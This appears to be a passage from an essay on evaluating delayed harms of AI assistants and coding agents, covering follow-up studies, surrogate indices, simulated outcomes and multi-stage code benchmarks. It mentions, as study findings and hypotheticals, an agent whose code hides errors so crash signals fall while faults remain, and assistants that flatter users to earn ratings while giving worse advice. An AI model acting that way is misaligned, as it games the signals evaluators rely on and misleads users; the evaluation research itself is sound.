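Better examination is most clearly justified for flaws in the output. AI reviewers already find many bugs that people noticed only after the code was merged, and these reviewers have improved quickly. Evaluators could use them now to avoid much of the wait for flaws to surface, if they also count false alarms. Evaluators would still need some follow-up to learn which flaws the reviewers miss, because a benchmark of known bugs can't show that.

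When the harm depends on circumstances outside the transcript, an evaluator may be able to identify it by obtaining the missing facts, such as the rest of the project or the user's insurance policy. If those facts don't exist yet, the evaluator can check only whether the assistant asked sensible questions and stated its assumptions.

When harm depends on the user, a transcript can reveal a dangerous answer or a risky pattern, but it can't replace observing what people do. Experiments like Bean and colleagues' can provide some of that evidence before release.

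None of these studies shows what share of all later harm comes from each cause. A reviewer who finds 64% of known bugs in open-source code might therefore prevent most of the harm from AI-written software. But if the worst failures come from unexpected growth or misuse, the same reviewer could prevent only a small part of it.

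## Measuring outcomes after the transcript ends

A reviewer can't tell from a transcript what the user will do next or how large an online shop will become. Evaluators can study harms that depend on such things by tracking what happens after a sample of real answers, predicting later outcomes from early signals, simulating the consequences, or making a coding agent build on its own earlier work. Only the first method lets them observe actual harm, and it takes the longest.

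### Following a sample of real answers

Drug regulators face a similar problem. MDedge, a medical news site, notes that most of the main trials behind US drug approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Rare or slow harms may therefore appear only after approval, when more people take the drug for longer.

In a study in *JAMA*, Downing, Shah and colleagues followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. They looked for withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and FDA safety communications. According to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017), 32% of the drugs had at least one such event, and the median time from approval to the first was 4.2 years. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, and the rest were warnings or communications,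 which can make a drug safer to use without removing it from the market.

These figures depend on what researchers count. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs, with a median of 2.2 years to the first. But most of those 36 drugs received ordinary new label warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Some harms take much longer to surface. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older study in which only half of all new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction.

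Evaluators could follow an AI assistant's answers in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of answers on the day the assistant gives them, and record the model version.
2. Find out whether each user acted on the answer.
3. Check for harm at fixed times, such as after a week, three months and a year.
4. Have reviewers judge whether the answer contributed to each harm.
5. Estimate the rate of harm with survival analysis, treating users who drop out as censored.

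Case reports start from a harm, so they can't show how many similar answers did no damage. A random sample of answers provides that number, but it has to be large.

Suppose researchers follow 10,000 answers, one answer in 1,000 causes harm, and 30% of the harms surface before the follow-up ends. On average the sample contains 10 real cases, of which the researchers observe 3. If the cases are independent, the chance of observing none is

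$$P(0) = e^{-3} \approx 0.05$$

One such study in twenty would find no harm at all.

The same calculation applies when researchers find no harm. If they observe no cases in 10,000 answers, they can be 95% confident that the rate of *observable* harm is below about 3 in 10,000. To get the upper limit for all harm, they divide that figure by the share of harms that surface in time. The limit is 1 in 1,000 if the share is 30%, and 3 in 1,000 if it is 10%. Researchers who don't know the discovery lag therefore can't calculate this limit.

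Comparing two models is harder. A second model that causes twice as much harm would produce 6 observed cases on average, but about 15% of the time it would produce 3 or fewer. With 100,000 answers per model, the expected counts are 30 and 60, and researchers would rarely confuse the two models.

Some users also won't reply. If half of them ignore the follow-up questions, the expected count in the original example falls to 1.5, and the chance of observing nothing rises to 22%. The bias could be worse if people who were seriously harmed are less able or willing to answer.

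Researchers can find more cases of harm with the same effort by sampling risky questions more heavily. If one in 100 answers about drug doses causes harm, 10,000 of them would cause about 100 harms, of which researchers would observe 30. The result would apply only to questions about doses.

### Attribution and privacy

The main weakness of follow-up is that many bad outcomes would have happened anyway. Suppose the 10,000 users had all asked about symptoms, and 20 of them would have gone to hospital during the follow-up whatever the assistant told them. If its answers cause three more admissions, the researchers count 23. But chance alone would typically move the count up or down by four or five (the square root of 20), so they can't distinguish the three extra cases from random variation.

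A randomised comparison solves this in principle. A company could give a new version of the assistant to half its users and keep the rest on the old one. But if the old version caused no extra admissions, the company would need about 370,000 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

A study needs fewer answers if a doctor reviews each case, because she can read the conversation and rule out admissions that had nothing to do with it. She may still be unsure, as with the man with double vision, whose own doctor had also reassured him. Code is easier to attribute if the commit names the AI tool.

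Follow-up also requires linking a private conversation to later events in the user's life. The details that help a reviewer attribute a harm, such as the drug, the dose and the date of admission, can also identify the patient. Removing them protects the patient's privacy but makes the case harder to judge. As a compromise, an independent group could hold the linked records and give the company only totals and anonymised summaries.

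Researchers can safeguard users by asking for their consent to follow up, but people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Someone who asked about debts or an abortion may not want a company to contact her a year later. If such questions carry more risk than average, a study of volunteers will underestimate the harm.

Follow-up questions can change the result. A man who is asked whether anyone has checked his will may have it checked and discover, years earlier than he otherwise would have, that it has the wrong number of witnesses. This is good for him and his children, but his discovery lag no longer represents the lag for people nobody contacted.

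### Early signals in place of later outcomes

Researchers can avoid a long wait if early signals predict the outcome they care about. The usual method is the surrogate index, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) developed in *The Surrogate Index* for programmes such as job training, whose results may take years to appear.

It needs an older group of cases for which researchers know both the early signals and the final outcome. They use this group to estimate the average outcome Y for any combination of early signals S and background characteristics X:

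$$\mu(s,x) = E[\,Y \mid S=s,\ X=x\,]$$

They then apply this prediction to a new experiment where only the early signals are available. The estimated long-term effect is the treated group's average prediction minus the control group's.

As a made-up example for code, suppose the early signal is a crash report within a month of the merge and the outcome is a serious failure within two years. In the older data, 10% of changes with an early crash report later fail seriously, compared with 1% of changes without one. If 20% of the old agent's changes have an early crash report, its expected failure rate is

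$$0.20 \times 10\% + 0.80 \times 1\% = 2.8\%$$

Only 5% of a new agent's changes have early crash reports, so the same formula predicts a failure rate of 1.45%. After one month, the company could report that serious failures will fall by almost half.

Athey and colleagues show that this reasoning requires three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** The treated and control groups must be comparable, which random assignment ensures.
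- **Surrogacy.** The treatment must affect the final outcome only through the early signals.
- **Comparability.** The early signals must predict the outcome in the new group as they did in the old one.

A new model can easily violate the last two. Suppose the new agent has learned to write code that continues without an error message when something goes wrong, like Claude Code's page reader in ArchiveBox. Crash reports fall, but the faults remain, and 2.8% of the changes still fail within two years. The prediction is wrong because a month without crashes no longer predicts later failures as it did for the old agent. Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. If people who click on informative ads often buy the product, clicks are a useful signal of sales. But clickbait gets clicks from people with no interest in the product, so clicks no longer predict sales in the same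 way. They suggest adding a second signal, such as time spent on the website. For code, researchers could add checks for wrong or missing results.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a randomised trial of a job-training programme in Riverside, California, that raised participants' average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They hid the later results and tried to predict them from the early ones, using 13,725 people from three other sites as the older group.

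| Quarters of early data | Effect on employment so far | Nine-year effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 2 | 8.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 4 | 11.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After six quarters the index was close to the true final effect, while the effect observed so far was almost twice as large. Researchers could therefore have used a year and a half of data instead of waiting nine years. With only one quarter of data, however, the index was badly wrong and its standard error was just 0.3 points, so the usual 95% interval would have excluded the true value by a wide margin. Researchers could not have known from the early data alone that six quarters were enough. Athey and colleagues want researchers to build a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies,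 so that later studies of similar programmes can rely on them.

Online platforms have used early signals for longer than AI evaluators have. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that changes that look good in a short experiment rarely prove harmful in a long one. At Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 experiments.

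The exceptions are more relevant to AI assistants. Reversals were more common when a platform changed the quality of its content. In one experiment, Facebook stopped penalising clickbait and other low-quality material for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active than other users by most measures, but after two years it was less active. When Facebook sent people fewer, more relevant notifications in another experiment, they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. An assistant that flatters its users could similarly get high ratings in the first month and disappoint them later.

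These results concern activity and revenue, which platforms record automatically. Harm from advice is rarer and harder to observe, so early signals of it are likely to be weaker.

The workshop participants generally agreed that an index works only for experiments of the kind that produced it, and that it goes out of date. Teams can also game it. If people who are active after seven days tend to stay, a team might send everyone a notification every seven days, which raises the early figure without making anyone more likely to stay. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a platform needs at least some long experiments to check its early signals. But teams usually stop an experiment early when its results are very bad, so even then the platform has little evidence about how well the signals predict serious damage.

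### Simulated consequences

Outcomes can be simulated without a long wait or an older group of cases. Liang and colleagues developed a method that shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate an answer. They tested it on chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and university courses. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the users and predicted the results of their choices. For each kind of advice, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons between chatbot conversations as training data.

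Researchers trained some chatbots on ratings given at the end of the conversation and others on ratings given after a simulated outcome. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the true value of the shopping advice fell below zero, so users would have done better to buy nothing. With ratings given after the simulated outcome, both satisfaction and true value rose.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use one of two shopping chatbots in ten scenarios. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the chatbot. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everybody rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product. True utility in the table is scored as in the television example, from −1 for an unsuitable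 purchase to 1 for the cheapest suitable one.

| Result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned purchases) | 64% | 23% |

An evaluation that stopped when the conversation ended would have rated the two chatbots about equally. Checking whether the product met the requirement was enough to tell them apart.

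Training with hindsight also improved the shopping chatbot's scores on tests of truthfulness unrelated to shopping. On one set of tests for invented facts, its average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings left it almost unchanged at 0.43.

The experiment is good evidence for simple consequences specified in advance. Its designers knew which feature each customer needed and which products had it. They did not include a television that breaks after 14 months, or a customer who can't pay her rent because she bought a television. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with several stages and complicated causes will need more adaptable simulations.

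A simulator can only show consequences that its makers anticipated or its model can predict, and its independence from the assistant's claims doesn't help if both systems make the same mistake. If a simulator had also treated sodium bromide as a harmless salt substitute, it would have predicted a healthy patient after three months, giving the evaluator another reason to approve the advice.

The simulator also has to predict what people will do, and Bean and colleagues' simulated patients predicted real patients' choices poorly. Evaluators could test a simulator on old conversations with known outcomes, including harms that took a long time to appear. The simulator's model would have to predate any reports of those harms, because otherwise it might repeat those reports instead of predicting the harms.

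### Agents that build on their own code

For code, evaluators can run the later stages of a project instead of predicting them. They ask an agent to write a program and then repeatedly ask it for changes, so problems from poor early decisions appear within hours instead of months.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add other languages, more complex search patterns and automatic corrections. At each stage the agent receives the new request and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. An agent whose first version handles only Python has to rewrite much of it when a later stage adds JavaScript. An ordinary benchmark would have ended after the first stage and scored that version as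 correct.

None of the 15 models solved any problem from start to finish. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. Each stage's tests include those from earlier stages, so one early mistake can make a model fail every later stage. When Orlanski and colleagues counted only the tests for each new stage, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of the stages.

They also measured what they call structural erosion, the concentration of a program's complexity in a few complicated functions. They give each function a weight,

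$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)}$$

where CC is the number of independent paths through the function and SLOC its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than 10 paths. Suppose a program has one function with 16 paths and 100 lines, which weighs 16 × 10 = 160, and ten small ones with 4 paths and 25 lines, which weigh 20 each. Its erosion is 160/360, or 44%. If the agent adds the next feature to the large function, bringing it to 24 paths and 144 lines, the function weighs 288 and erosion rises to 59%. The program may still pass every test.

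Erosion increased in 77% of the runs. Telling the agents to write cleaner code improved the first version but did not slow the later decline. On average, the agents' code was twice as eroded as the code in 473 public Python projects, although those projects were different programs with different histories. Erosion is an early signal, and the benchmark doesn't show how many real failures it leads to.

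Agents passed the most basic tests at 64.6% of stages at the start of a problem and 35.5% at the end. Harder requests in the later stages may explain some of this decline. To separate their effect from that of the agent's own earlier code, researchers could run the late stages twice, once with that code and once with a clean version by an experienced programmer.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds its 100 tasks from existing human projects. Each task uses two versions of a project, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. An AI system tries to develop the older version until it passes the newer version's tests. One agent, the Architect, studies the failing tests and writes up to five requests, which a second agent, the Programmer, carries out. They repeat this for up to 20 rounds.

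After each round the code receives a score *a* for its progress. If the old version passes 60 tests and the new one passes 100, code that passes 80 has closed half the gap and scores 0.5. Code that passes only 45 scores −0.25, because it has broken a quarter of what worked before. The overall score is a weighted average in which each round counts γ times as much as the one before, so later rounds matter more when γ is above 1. Over three rounds it is

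$$\frac{a_1 + \gamma a_2 + \gamma^2 a_3}{1 + \gamma + \gamma^2}$$

If one agent scores 0.5 in each of three rounds and another scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, both get 0.5 overall with γ = 1. With γ = 2, the steady agent still gets 0.5, but the improving one gets 0.63. Chen and colleagues found that the choice of γ changes the ranking. Models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and MiniMax did relatively better when early progress counted more, while those from Kimi, GLM and Qwen did relatively better when later progress counted more.

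Most of the 20 models finished fewer than a quarter of the tasks without ever breaking a test that had passed before. Only two models, both Claude Opus, did so in more than half. On tasks they solved, 15 of the 20 models followed surface conventions such as line length and naming better than the human developers did, but all 20 did worse on an index of how easy the code is to maintain. A reviewer who judged the code by its neatness could therefore overestimate how maintainable it is.

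The main limitation of both benchmarks is that their creators choose which future conditions the code faces. SWE-CI uses only periods in which a project's dependencies (the outside components it relies on) did not change, so it leaves out failures that occur when a dependency changes. Neither benchmark includes years of growing traffic or real attackers. Devin's web request, which has no time limit, would pass every stage unless a test made the search service stop responding.

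### Whether late findings still help

Drugs often stay in use for decades, so a warning after four years can still protect many patients. AI models may not stay in use that long. OpenAI, for example, planned to remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT 174 days after its release.

Suppose a model introduces flaws at a constant rate for T days, and people need m days to find half of any group of flaws. The share they have found by the model's last day is

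$$1 - \frac{1 - 2^{-T/m}}{(T/m)\ln 2}$$

This is about 13% with T = 174 and Li and Paxson's median of 438 days, and about 4% with GitHub's 218 weeks. A company that waited for flaws to be discovered would know very little about the model by the time it retired the model.

A model's code and advice stay in use after the transcript ends. If records show which model wrote which lines, developers who discover a flaw late can check that model's other code for similar flaws. A company that learns its model gave a dangerous answer about drug doses can warn the people who received it, provided it kept the conversations and has permission to contact them.

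Researchers can also use a late finding to test the current model, by giving it the original question or programming task and seeing whether it makes the same mistake. If it does, people are still at risk; otherwise, the finding matters mainly to those who relied on the old answer.

It is unclear how often such mistakes carry over from one model to the next. The security company Veracode reports that the average share of AI-written code passing its security tests has hardly changed across generations of models. This suggests that what people learn about one model may still apply to the next, although Veracode, like Theori, has a commercial interest in such results. The mistakes may also have changed even if the average hasn't. If an old model fails 40 of 100 tasks because of unsafe database queries and a new one fails 40 others because of missing access checks, the pass rate is the same,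 but tests for the old mistake would find nothing in the new code. Theori's applications suggest that such a shift has partly happened, since injection flaws have become rare.

Results are similarly mixed for code that agents have to extend, according to the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*. GPT-5.5 fully passed 29 of the 196 stages at high effort. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later, fully passed 32 at very high effort and 29 at medium effort.

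| Model and effort | Stages fully passed | Erosion | Redundant or duplicated lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 32% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 23% |
| GPT-6 Astra, very high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 16% |

A team that had learned to watch for overgrown functions in GPT-5.5's code would have good reason to keep doing so, but a warning about redundant code would be partly out of date. On SWE-CI, newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, so detailed results there may become outdated sooner.

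The problem gets worse when companies release models faster than outcomes can be measured. Suppose a company releases a new model every six months and each follow-up takes two years. By the time the results for one model are complete, the company is releasing its fourth successor. The value of the results then depends on how many kinds of mistake the new model shares with the old one.

| Kinds of mistake that survive each replacement | Still present after four replacements |
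|---|---|
| 90% | 66% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 50% | 6% |

These percentages are hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real ones for delayed harms. Researchers could estimate them by taking the tasks where each model's failures were discovered late and rerunning them on all its successors.

The company could also follow a sample from every model in the same way, so that it always has some results for recent ones. After two years it would have 24 months of data on the first model and six on the fourth, and could compare all four at six months. Suppose 30% of the harms discovered over two years for the first model had surfaced in the first six months. If the fourth model has 12 known harms after six months, the company would predict 40 after two years. But if the new model's mistakes are subtler and only 15% surface in the first six months, the correct figure is 80.

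This is the same comparability problem, but the company can now check its predictions. Six months later it will have two years of data on the second model and can see whether the first model's 30% would have predicted the result. If the same share predicts the results accurately for several models in a row, it becomes a more credible guide to the next one. A model built very differently could still depart from the pattern, and the company would find out only after people had used it for a long time.
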